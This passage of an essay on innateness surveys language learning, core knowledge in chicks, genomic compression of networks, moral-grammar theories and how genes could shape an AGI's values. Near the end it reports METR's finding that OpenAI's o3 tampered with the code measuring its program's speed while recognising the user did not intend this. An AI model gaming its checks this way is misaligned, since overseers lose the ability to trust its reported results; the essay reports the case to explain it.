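Futrell and Mahowald expect more resemblance than this. They think language models can suggest how brains learn and represent language, though the models don't replace theories of it. They cite vision as a precedent. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise objects had developed edge detectors in its early layers, and that its later layers resembled later stages of the primate visual system. Futrell and Mahowald explain this by the "contravariance principle", according to which hard problems have fewer solutions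 than easy ones. There are scores of ways to sort a list of numbers, but perhaps only a few to recognise a face in any light or make sense of any sentence. Brains and networks that can do these harder tasks should therefore work in similar ways.

The precedent is less helpful for understanding innateness. The vision networks were convolutional, so their designers had given them a helpful prior. And even if a brain and a network reach the same solution, the brain may not have learned it. The solution could have evolved, just as birds inherit wings that work by the same aerodynamics as airplane wings.

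Futrell and Mahowald also argue that modern networks have undermined an old reason for believing in Universal Grammar. Statisticians used to think that a learner must choose from a limited range of hypotheses, or it would memorise its data and generalise badly, and Universal Grammar provided such a limit. But networks large enough to memorise all their training data often generalise better than smaller networks, because they can represent almost any pattern while still favouring simple ones. Innate biases could therefore be soft preferences from many sources, some specific to language and some not. This is a good reply to the claim that strict limits are logically necessary, but it doesn't show that a preference for simplicity is enough. The simplest rule is sometimes wrong, as when a learner moves the first "is" to form a question.

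In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Philip Resnik imagines aliens who learned to write by reading everything humans have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks can do it by sensing electricity and dolphins by using echoes. Resnik thinks different learners are unlikely to converge on the same solution for language because it breaks down into very different subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process sound, syntax and meaning together, and that a dolphin scientist would learn a lot from a shark. That is a good reason to study language models, but someone who has seen only transformers could be as wrong about the cortex as a scientist who had seen only sharks would be about how dolphins hunt.

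Howitt and Lidz accuse Futrell and Mahowald of posing as moderates while siding with people who think language models have made linguistic theory unnecessary. They also point out, as do McDermott-Hinman and Feiman, that the models follow a different learning path from children. This is a serious objection, because learners with different biases can end up with the same grammar, and their early mistakes may be the best evidence of how they learned it. The evidence for this difference is mixed. In a 2023 study that Chemla and Nefdt cite, Linnea Evanson and colleagues found that models, like children, mastered subject-verb agreement in statements before they mastered it in questions. But models don't seem to learn words in the same order as children.

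Rawski and Heinz dispute the distinctions. They argue that every learner has some hard limits and that a bias that comes from one particular architecture is specific rather than general. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every learner would be domain-specific by that definition. Cognitive scientists usually ask whether a learner's biases restrict it to learning language, and the biases of neural networks don't.

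In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald claim less than many of their critics suggest. They argue that language models are evidence only against the idea that innate biases must be rigid and specific to language, not against innate biases in general. Even that evidence is convincing only for learners with a great deal of text, because no model has yet matched children when trained on as little language as a child receives. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge this gap, but think better general learning algorithms are more likely to close it than built-in grammar. They also say that a structure no model could learn from human-scale data would be informative.

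### What a model of the cortex would add

A working model of the cortex would test Byrnes's claim far more directly. Nobody can build one yet, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the cortex learns, or even whether all of it learns in the same way. If they agreed, researchers could give the model the cortex's learning rules and large-scale wiring, with starting connections that encoded nothing useful. The model could then learn from recordings of what one child saw and heard, while a simpler system did the brainstem's job of directing attention to voices and faces.

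If this model learned the rules that small transformers fail to learn, the usual objections about backpropagation and engineers' benchmarks would no longer apply. It would also predict things a transformer can't, such as which part of the cortex would come to process language and how well the right hemisphere could take over if the left were missing. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might lack a feature of the cortex that nobody had recognised as important.

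Success wouldn't rule out every form of Universal Grammar, because evolution might have tuned the human cortex partly for language. But researchers could change the model's settings one at a time, which they can't do with a child. They could replace the settings of its language areas with those of its visual areas, or with a chimpanzee's, and see what it could no longer learn. If it lost only the ability to learn grammar, nativists would have found something innate and specific to language in a cortex that otherwise learned from scratch.

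## Whether the result for language extends to other abilities

An AGI would need to do much more than talk. It would have to recognise objects, find its way around and predict what people and things will do next. The language debate might seem to settle these cases too:

1. Language is the strongest case for innate, specialised knowledge in the human cortex.
2. A general learner can acquire language without such knowledge.
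3. So a general learner can probably acquire the cortex's other abilities without it.

The second step is still unproven, because no model has learned a five-year-old's grammar from as few words as a five-year-old has heard. The first step also has a problem, because the best-argued case for innateness isn't necessarily the most likely one. Language is the best-argued case partly because linguists can say exactly which sentences people reject, whereas nobody has an equally exact description of what people know about falling cups.

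Language is unlikely to rely on much built-in knowledge, because it is so new. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) dates the first vertebrates to about 500 million years ago and modern humans to a few hundred thousand. Evolution has therefore had more than a thousand times as long to prepare brains for objects, space and predators as for grammar. Languages have also adapted to their learners, whereas predators do not adapt to make themselves easier for prey to spot. Zador, a neuroscientist, suspects that language and reasoning were fairly easy for evolution to add once the rest of the brain was in place. If so, a general learner could learn grammar with little built-in knowledge and still need more of it for abilities that mice have, such as spotting predators.

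The inference from language to other abilities is stronger if cortical uniformity is true. The algorithm that learns grammar would then also handle vision and planning, so its success with grammar would be evidence of what it can do elsewhere. People might still have innate knowledge of objects, since evolution could have built in things that a child would otherwise learn more slowly. But an engineer mainly wants to know which innate knowledge a learner can't do without.

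### Objects and number at first sight

According to the core knowledge hypothesis, humans and many animals have ancient, specialised systems for reasoning about objects, space, number and other agents. Five-month-old infants look longer at scenes in which a hidden object seems to have stopped existing, as if surprised. But they have had five months to learn that objects persist. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) therefore recommends studying newly hatched chicks, which can walk and feed themselves almost at once.

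In one experiment, chicks had become attached to a small object, as they normally would to their mother. They saw four copies of it disappear behind one screen and one behind another, and then saw some copies move between the screens. The chicks went to the screen that now hid more copies.

Those chicks had seen objects before, but Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024), in *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, tested chicks that had hatched in the dark and seen nothing before the test. Two screens flashed patterns of dots that varied randomly in size and spacing. On one screen the number of dots stayed at 4 or at 12, and on the other it switched between them. Of the time they spent near either screen, females spent about two thirds near the constant number and males about one third. The researchers had predicted this difference because male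 chicks are more attracted to novelty. The effects were modest, but both sexes could evidently tell 4 from 12. It is more doubtful that chicks associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right, a claim Shaki and Fischer (2015) question in *Newborn chicks need no number tricks*.

Some of what chicks know about objects depends on experience. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes chicks that grew up seeing a single virtual object. They learned to recognise it if it had surfaces, but not if it was a line drawing. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), convolutional networks given images similar to those the chicks saw solved the same recognition tasks.

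Hatching chicks in the dark doesn't rule out earlier learning either, because waves of activity cross their retinas before they hatch. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained small transformers on simulated waves, using settings based on recordings from chicks. The networks had almost no built-in assumptions about images beyond dividing them into small squares. They learned to respond similarly to images that came within 0.3 seconds of each other. Their early layers became sensitive to edges and their later layers to shapes, as in newborn animals. Some structure that looks innate could therefore come from learning before birth, though the experiment didn't test number or object permanence.

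### Learning about objects from video

Researchers have also tested whether a general learner can acquire core knowledge, much as BabyLM does for grammar. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) studied V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. It predicts an abstract description of the hidden part rather than the exact pixels, and it has to learn how to form these descriptions too. They showed it pairs of clips, one of them physically impossible, and counted the clip it predicted worse as the one it judged impossible. On the IntPhys test, it picked out the impossible clip 98% of the time, while untrained networks did little better than guessing. A version trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance. But V-JEPA showed no clear gain over untrained networks on solidity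 or collisions.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on video from cameras that children wore on their heads. The network saw one frame, plus a tenth of a frame from less than half a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. After 868 hours of video, it scored close to 100% on most parts of a test of what happens when a hand moves objects. A version trained on 132 hours of one child's video did about as well on most tasks. The test covered very short events and left out object permanence, which requires a longer memory.

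Results have been much worse on IntPhys 2, which uses more realistic scenes. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from three children's point of view. It scored 50%, the same as guessing. A larger version trained on 1.73 million hours scored 52%, while people scored 96%. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports scores of roughly 55 to 68% for a range of models in June 2026.

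Far more data closed most of the gap for grammar but barely helped here. Su and colleagues suggest that the models need to act, since children can push things and see what happens. The models may also lack a prior that infants have. This possibility is hard to dismiss because chicks raised with only one object show object permanence, according to *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

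### Skilled newborns and the brainstem

Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, because animals wouldn't have enough time to learn it even with a much better learning algorithm than any we know. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

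Byrnes can accept nearly all of this. Spiders have no cortex, and a mammal's brainstem has its own circuits for vision and movement, which could produce a newborn's skills. Deer mice might have an inborn reward for certain kinds of digging and learn the rest by practice. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single unit and never considers that the cortex might differ greatly from the brainstem when it comes to learning.

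Versace and Vallortigara describe a theory that similarly divides face recognition between two mechanisms. Human newborns and inexperienced chicks both prefer patterns with two spots above one, arranged like eyes and a mouth. One mechanism, perhaps in the human midbrain, draws the newborn to such patterns, and the other learns what particular individuals look like.

The chicks that could tell 4 dots from 12 are a harder case for Byrnes. In a second group of chicks, Lorenzi and colleagues measured the activity of a gene that neurons switch on when they are active. Its activity differed between changing and constant numbers in several parts of the pallium, the bird's counterpart of the cortex, which Byrnes thinks learns from scratch. But these areas may only have been reacting to signals from elsewhere, and the researchers didn't measure the midbrain. A better test would be to switch off the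 pallium before the chicks first saw the dots and see whether they still had a preference.

Even if the brainstem reply is correct, the knowledge is still innate, but in a different part of the brain. An engineer who copied the cortex but not the brainstem might leave out whatever helps a newborn keep track of objects.

### Getting a skill through the genome

Zador also asks how genes could specify a brain. A complete wiring list would have to name a target for each of about 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking out one of 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so the list would need

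10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome holds about six billion bits, so a list of every connection in the brain would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in it. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring the brain.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador (2024), tested how much skill such rules can encode. They trained an ordinary network on a task, then trained a much smaller "genomic" network to reproduce its connections. Given the labels of any two neurons, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. They alternated these two steps 500 times, which pushed the large network towards connections that the small one could reproduce. They then used the small network to generate a large one and tested it without further training.

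| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. A network for playing the video game *BeamRider* was compressed about 3,500-fold and still played well from the start. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that recurrent networks can also become far more compressible without performing worse.

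These results help nativists, because they show that a small genome could give a network a specific skill before it learns anything. The cortex would need far more compression than these networks did. But each neuron's label gets only slightly longer as the network grows, from 10 binary digits for 800 neurons to 34 for ten billion, so a small set of rules could in principle wire a very large network.

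The experiment doesn't rebut Byrnes's argument from random wiring, because each neuron had its own label. When the researchers shuffled all the generated connections in the digit network, its score fell to chance, but this is a more drastic change than mixing up neighbours. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes more relevant work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used simulated evolution to set only the probability that one type of neuron connects to another. Some of their networks could carry out simple computations and control movement without learning. A circuit with random wiring between individual cells may therefore be useful from the start.

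Other results from Shuvaev and colleagues fit better with the idea of a general learner. The compressed photograph network started ahead but didn't learn any faster. The compressed digit network learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one with random connections. When the researchers used parts of the photograph network to help another network read house numbers, the first two layers sped up learning and the last two slowed it down. The early layers seem to contain features useful for many images, while the last ones are tied to the original categories. If what an animal will need to learn is unpredictable, inheriting general features may help it more than inheriting specialised ones.

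The method also differs from evolution in an important way because it feeds what each network learns back into the next "genome", while animals can't write what they have learned into their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but expect natural selection to have a similar effect over time.

### What designers would have to copy

Byrnes argues that a learning algorithm is much easier to reverse-engineer than a trained brain. A trained neural network may contain millions of features that nobody designed and that researchers struggle to explain, but the basic rule that produced them, which adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error, fits on one line. If the cortex learns from scratch, engineers need to find its version of this rule, along with its architecture and settings, but don't have to decode what any adult has learned. If the cortex also contains innate knowledge,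 they would have to discover that knowledge or get training to recreate it. The genome limits everything innate to less than a gigabyte, including the instructions for building the rest of the body. But short instructions can still be hard to decipher, especially when they only work inside a living cell. Byrnes thinks it could take five years or a hundred to understand the learning parts of the brain well enough.

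Engineers may not need all the innate knowledge that animals have. Shuvaev and colleagues use a simple model to show why evolution favours animals that are competent at birth:

p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − a(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the chance that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is how often it does the right thing, and *a* is how dangerous mistakes are. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and two animals never learn. After 20 steps, an animal that is right 94% of the time has an 89% chance of being alive, while an animal that is right 10% of the time has a 15% chance. Even if the second animal may be able to learn very well, it will probably die before learning helps it.

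For an AI in training, *a* is usually close to zero. It can fail millions of times in a simulation, and once it has learned a skill, engineers can copy its weights into every later system. Zador suggests that training an artificial network takes the place of both evolution and learning. Designers with enough data and computing power can therefore do without many of the priors that mainly save an animal time. GPT-5.4 learned grammatical rules that models trained on about as many words as a child encounters did not, and AlphaZero learned from games against itself instead of human games. Robots that learn in the real world benefit more from such priors because their mistakes can break things.

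However, more data can't replace every prior. It won't help if the data fit the right and wrong answers equally well, or if the learner never considers the right answer. Either problem may explain the larger V-JEPA's failure on IntPhys 2.

### What culture supplies

Even the right algorithm might achieve little without the right things to learn from. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) argues that human intelligence depends less on the power of individual minds than on language and other parts of culture. Languages contain concepts that hardly anyone could invent alone. Telling 4 dots from 12 doesn't require language, since chicks can do it, but people without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers.

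Deaf children who have not learned a conventional sign language also have trouble with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people believe. These children may miss out on much besides language, so their difficulties don't prove that the lack of language caused them. Experiments that keep people's other experience the same provide better evidence. In these experiments, people learn new categories more easily when the categories have names.

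Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the brain's language areas aren't active when people do arithmetic or think about other people's beliefs. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language could help a person develop an ability that later works without it. Adults who lose language after a stroke can often still understand what others are thinking, which fits this explanation. Lupyan and colleagues predict that AI systems trained without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds.

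On this view, language matters to other abilities because people use it to learn them, whether or not grammar is innate. A perfect copy of the cortex's learning algorithm would still need something like a childhood. Even a gifted child who never goes to school has adults to imitate and tools other people invented. Designers could probably supply much of this with text, video and a simulated world to practise in. An AGI could start with the languages and ideas people already have, whereas the deaf children in Nicaragua had to build a language together.

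## Whether morality is learned the way grammar is

Some philosophers and psychologists think children acquire moral rules much as nativists say they acquire grammar, with help from innate principles that they couldn't have worked out from what adults tell them. They call these principles a moral grammar. John Rawls suggested the comparison with language in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Susan Dwyer, John Mikhail and Marc Hauser later developed it into a theory. If the theory is right, the designers of a brain-like AGI might have to build in some moral principles.

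### The case for a moral grammar

Few English speakers can explain why "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" sounds fine but "Frank is more foolish than Joe's" doesn't. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, argue that moral judgement is similar. People easily judge unfamiliar acts, but often can't say what principle they are using. They can't be relying on a list of forbidden acts, because the possible acts are endless. Hauser and colleagues propose unconscious principles with slots for the agent, the intention, the action and the harm, so that a few principles cover any number of cases. Cultures would then differ in their exceptions, as languages differ in their parameters. For example, every culture restricts killing, but some have allowed or even required killing to restore a family's honour.

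Their best-known evidence comes from stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone acts.

| Who acts | What happens | Participants who found it permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | Pushes a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path | 11% |
| Ned | Diverts the trolley onto a loop leading back to the five, where a heavy man's body stops it | 55% |
| Oscar | Diverts it onto the same loop, where a heavy weight stops it but a man in front of the weight dies | 72% |
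| Denise | Diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person | 89% |

Ned and Oscar each pull a lever, and each time one man dies and five live. But Ned's plan works only if the trolley hits the man, while Oscar's would work just as well if the man weren't there. The answers fit an old ethical principle called the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a foreseen side effect of doing enough good can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means is not.

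Mikhail (2007) argued that children make such distinctions too early, and with too little instruction, to have learned them. Three- and four-year-olds use intentions to distinguish acts with the same result, and they treat theft as a different kind of offence from wearing pyjamas to school. Recorded conversations suggest that parents seldom explain moral rules to young children, and mostly say things like "no!" and "don't!" when they bring them up. Since nobody teaches four-year-olds about means and side effects, Mikhail concluded that they must have an innate grasp of something like the principle of double effect.

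This version of the argument is weaker than the one about grammar. Most of the evidence about young children concerns telling deliberate acts from accidents, which is easier than telling a means from a side effect. Even that ability develops slowly. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found that between the ages of four and eight, children come to rely more on intention and less on outcome, first when they judge how naughty someone was and later when they decide on a punishment. Innate principles could mature that slowly, but children could also learn them in four years. Hauser and colleagues themselves treated it as an open question whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to build a moral grammar.

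### The narrowest rule that fits

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that children can learn moral rules from the evidence they get, if they are good statisticians. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) explains the idea with a game. A friend owns dice with between six and ten sides, picks one in secret and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up below six. A ten-sided die would do that about once in 4,000 tries and a six-sided die about once in nine, so the six-sided die is the better guess. When several nested hypotheses fit the data, the smallest is usually the most probable. Psychologists call this the size principle and had already used it to explain how children learn what words refer to.

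Moral rules can be nested in the same way. Harms that people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee. If a rule h forbids |h| kinds of act, all equally likely to come up, then the probability of seeing n violations that all fit the rule is

P(d | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

Suppose a girl at nursery school is choosing between two rules. The narrow one, "Don't hurt people on purpose", forbids four kinds of act, such as biting and pushing someone off a swing. The wide one, "Don't do anything you know will hurt someone", forbids those four and four more, such as riding a tricycle through a crowd. She sees teachers scold five children, all for hurting someone on purpose. The probability of that is (1/4)⁵ under the narrow rule and (1/8)⁵ under the wide one, which is 32 times smaller. If she began with no preference, she is now 97% confident in the narrow rule, and she distinguishes intended from foreseen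 harm although nobody has mentioned the difference. If a teacher then scolds the boy on the tricycle, she must give up the narrow rule.

The result depends on what share of violations would be side effects if the wide rule were correct. If the share were only a tenth, five scoldings would favour the narrow rule by less than two to one, and she would need 33 to reach the same confidence. She also has to assume that teachers are equally likely to scold every violation. If they overlook the tricycle because they are busy, she will learn the wrong rule.

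Adults do seem to reason roughly like this. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post on the experiments by Nichols and colleagues, explains that people who saw examples of someone causing a bad outcome extended the rule to similar acts, but not to failing to prevent the outcome. A single example was enough, which the size principle can't easily explain. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have noticed that most rules forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it, and expect new rules to be similar. They taught some participants three unusual rules that also forbade allowing an outcome. These participants were more likely to assume that a new rule did too, and learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. This shows that experience can change the expectation, but not that experience created it, because people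 could also revise an innate expectation.

The evidence from children is less encouraging. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults and 120 children examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule, and asked whether the rule applied only to that group or to others too. Adults and seven- and eight-year-olds took account of how the examples had been drawn, while five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everyone however the examples had been drawn. That counts against an inborn tendency to think of rules as specific to one's own group, but among the children, the statistical skill showed up only in those who had already been learning rules for years.

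A nativist can also object that the girl at nursery school starts with too much. The size principle only helps her choose between rules she is already considering, and she can't consider either of these without some idea of what it means to do something on purpose. Grammar raised the same problem, since evidence for a rule doesn't help a learner who never thinks of that rule. The problem is less serious here. Cushman and Young (2011) point out that people also judge causes and intentions when nothing moral is at stake, as when someone knocks down some pins. A child needs those concepts to predict what people will do next. She also has to work out which of an act's effects was the goal, a problem that Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) have studied. If she can do that, she has most of what double effect requires. This understanding of other people is the "intuitive psychology" that Lake and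 colleagues include in a child's start-up software. Whether or not it is innate, it isn't specific to morality.

The experiments also cover only a small part of what people know. Adults recognise self-defence, duress, negligence and a duty to rescue, and nobody has shown that a statistical learner would learn all of these from a child's experience. May adds that many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are not intentional acts. A learner who prefers narrow rules needs evidence to widen them, but in these cases other people's complaints would provide it.

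### Where children get more help than with grammar

Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, argues that morality isn't innate, or at least that the evidence is unpersuasive. In a reply to Hauser and colleagues, Prinz points out that adults punish children for moral mistakes but rarely correct their grammar, so children get far more help with morals. People can also take on new values late in life, as religious converts do, apparently without the difficulty adults have learning a new language. And the differences between moral codes don't look like different settings of a few switches. Various cultures have permitted harm to criminals, outsiders, women and teenagers undergoing a rite of passage.

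Prinz thinks children learn morality mainly through emotions. When a child does something her parents dislike, they get angry, and the threat to their affection makes her sad. She comes to link the sadness with the act, which is the beginning of guilt, and she copies their anger when someone else does the same thing. On this account, people object to Frank's push because it is a vivid and typical killing. Ned's case is closer to a typical killing than Oscar's because Ned has to want the trolley to hit the man. Sinhababu, in *Unequal Vividness and Double Effect*, similarly argues that people imagine intended harms more vividly than side effects and so recoil from them more. Prinz's explanation is strained in places. To explain why people are slightly harder on Oscar than on Denise, he notes that Oscar's story describes the victim in 20 words and Denise's in ten. Researchers could at least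 test this easily by making the descriptions the same length.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny made a related objection in 2010. Adults organise children's moral education through stories, chores, games and gossip about who behaved badly, and they argue openly about moral rules. Nobody teaches or debates the grammatical rule that excludes "What will Selim sell his car and?" Sterelny accepts that moral thinking develops reliably and is probably an adaptation, but he thinks a well-organised environment can explain this without innate moral principles.

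People everywhere could share the same judgements about trolley problems without having a single moral faculty. Ron Mallon, another commentator on Hauser and colleagues, argues that several unrelated systems could produce the pattern. For instance, one might compare the number of lives at stake while another reacts to intended harm. Similarly, a linguist's rule can describe which sentences speakers accept without being represented in their minds.

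Chandra Sripada's 2008 paper compares three models of innate morality. In the simplest, people are born with particular rules, such as a ban on incest. In the second, they are born with principles that have adjustable settings, as Hauser proposes. Sripada prefers the third, in which people are born with biases that don't contain rules but make some rules more appealing and so more likely to spread. For example, people tend to feel disgust at the thought of sex with someone they grew up with, so a rule against it is easy to teach and hard to abolish. Such biases would explain why nearly all societies have rules about violence and sex while the details vary so much. Weak biases in a chain of learners can produce near-universal features of language in the same way. Sripada's preferred model fits the variety of real moral codes best of the three and requires the least innate moral content.

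### Infants and helpers

If some moral bias is innate, it might show up before children can understand any moral instruction. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported such an early bias. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it back down. Given a choice between the two characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

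Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results, so Kelsey Lucca and colleagues organised a much larger one with a plan registered in advance. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of these, 49% chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an object that wasn't alive, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The team later corrected a statistical detail in *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025), which didn't change the conclusions.

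The original result should therefore carry little weight. Infants may still judge helpers in other situations. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) describes four experiments in which infants' reactions to two helpers depended on how well they understood what the person being helped was trying to do. These findings need the same kind of large replication. Even a reliable preference for helpers would be closer to one of Sripada's biases than to a moral grammar, since an infant can like someone without judging that anyone did wrong.

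### Moral rules from text

Language models show how much of morality a learner can pick up from what people write. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgements by ordinary Americans. Given a short description of an act, Delphi judged whether the act was acceptable. Human raters agreed with 92% of its answers, compared with 52% for GPT-3, a much larger model with no special training in moral judgement. Delphi could also handle some exceptions, judging that killing a bear was wrong but that killing one to save your child was okay.

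Chatbots have since become much better at this. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". But chatbots receive extra training on people's preferences, which can distort their judgements. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that chatbots favoured doing nothing over acting in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Comparing models before and after the extra training suggested that this training was responsible, rather than the text they had learned from.

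These models show that a learner with no built-in moral grammar can acquire most everyday moral rules and their exceptions. They don't refute Mikhail's argument, for the same reason that GPT-3 didn't refute Chomsky's. Their training data include far more moral discussion than a child hears, including philosophers' essays on trolley problems. May suggests that AI could provide a fairer test if it learned under the same conditions as children. Researchers could adapt the ablation method by training a model on only as much conversation as a child hears, with every remark relevant to side effects removed, and testing whether it still judged Ned and Oscar differently.

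### Knowing a rule and caring about it

A model that passed that test would know what people condemn, and a child who knew grammar that well would have little left to learn. If she can predict how English speakers form questions, she can form them herself, and if she wants people to understand her, she has good reason to do it their way. When she predicts wrongly, she corrects the same knowledge she uses to speak.

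A learner who wrongly predicts moral talk corrects only her picture of what people approve of. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. He could learn to predict both judgements perfectly without feeling free to rob a villager. A con artist likewise needs an excellent grasp of what other people consider fair.

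On the stronger version of Hauser and colleagues' own theory of moral grammar, switching off the brain's emotional circuits would leave a person's moral judgements normal but seriously damage their behaviour. So an AGI programmed with the whole of moral grammar would judge moral questions competently but might not act on its judgements.

Prinz would say that such a machine doesn't make moral judgements, because in his view a judgement that stealing is wrong partly consists of a disposition to feel anger or guilt about stealing. Nichols (2002) takes an intermediate position, that people need both information about what is forbidden and an emotional response to treat an act as morally wrong rather than merely against the rules. In one of his experiments, people treated disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting at the table, more like moral violations than like ordinary bad manners.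 For an AGI's designers, whether prediction without feeling leads to good behaviour matters more than whether it counts as moral judgement.

Psychopathy offers a test of whether people can know right from wrong without being motivated to act on it, but the results conflict. People with strong psychopathic traits feel little guilt or empathy. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that they differed from others in what they would choose to do, but not in what they judged acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?* discusses the explanation that they can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it. But *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathic traits do affect judgements about frightening people, which standard dilemmas don't test. *Beyond Trolleyology* also describes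 a study of American adults in which the traits seemed to affect both people's understanding of society's standards and their own standards. In humans, then, moral knowledge is only partly separate from moral motivation. Someone who is unmoved by other people's fear may never learn exactly what is wrong with causing it.

An AI agent can recognise a rule and still break it. In 2025, the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When asked to write a faster program, it tampered with the code that measured the speed. Researchers then asked it ten times whether the user had intended this, and it answered no every time. Since it could recognise the rule, at least when asked, teaching it the rule again would not have fixed the problem. A more likely cause is that its training had rewarded high scores regardless of how it got them.

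Prediction can shape behaviour. A language model that continues a text by predicting what a considerate person would write next will write something considerate. Imitating good people therefore leads such a model to act well, at least until other training changes its behaviour. But the same model can continue a con artist's letter just as fluently, and predictive training does not favour one over the other. Prediction alone would do even less to make a brain-like AGI act well, because in Byrnes's scheme the part that learns to predict people is not the part that determines what is rewarding. The AGI could learn every rule its teachers mention and still care about those rules only as far as its innate drives, and what it learned under them, gave it a reason to.

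## What must be built in for a brain-like AGI to have human-like values

Most people care about fairness, even if they sometimes cheat, so something in human nature must give them a reason to. If the cortex learns from scratch, it is hard to see how genes could provide that reason. A newborn has no concept of fairness, and nothing in her genes determines which of her neurons will later represent it.

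### Why genes can't point to a concept

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner explained the problem in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), using the fear of death as an example. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Genes could help keep people alive by building a circuit that frightened them whenever they thought about dying.
2. The circuit would need input from neurons that are active when a person thinks about death and quiet otherwise.
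3. A newborn has no such neurons. She forms the concept over years, from dead insects, funerals and stories.
4. Her experience affects which neurons end up representing death, so they differ from one person to the next.
5. Genes therefore can't specify where to connect the circuit, and people's fear of death must arise in some other way.

By the same reasoning, Turner doubts that genes can build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about family, gaining power or cheating on a partner. Genes can build one that detects a cute face, because the nerve cells that carry images from the eye are in predictable places. An engineer who wants an AI to value trees has a similar problem, since nobody knows before training which parts of its network will represent trees. But the engineer can at least look inside the network after training.

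Turner objects to the suggestion that concepts end up in predictable places, as language does in most brains, arguing that people born blind use much of their cortex differently from sighted people and still come to care about others. A rough location also wouldn't be enough to link a feeling to the right thought, because two thoughts can involve the same kinds of information and provoke very different feelings. Byrnes gives the example of hearing that Xiu finds you cute and hearing that Fang does.

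Turner first guessed that genes had less than a 4% chance of reaching such concepts, raised the guess to 8% after talking with another researcher, and then lowered it to 3%. Turner therefore thinks human values come from fairly simple innate machinery, mainly rewards and settings for learning, combined with what each person learns.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that evolution built systems for regulating the body long before the cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from those systems, such as a racing heart, so its concept of a dangerous stranger with a weapon is connected to fear from the start. Turner asked for evidence that this works for abstract concepts. Fairness would be a harder case than the armed stranger, because it has no obvious bodily state of its own. Still, Kulveit's objection suggests that genes don't need to locate a concept if learning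 connects it to something they have already put in place.

### Crude detectors that train better ones

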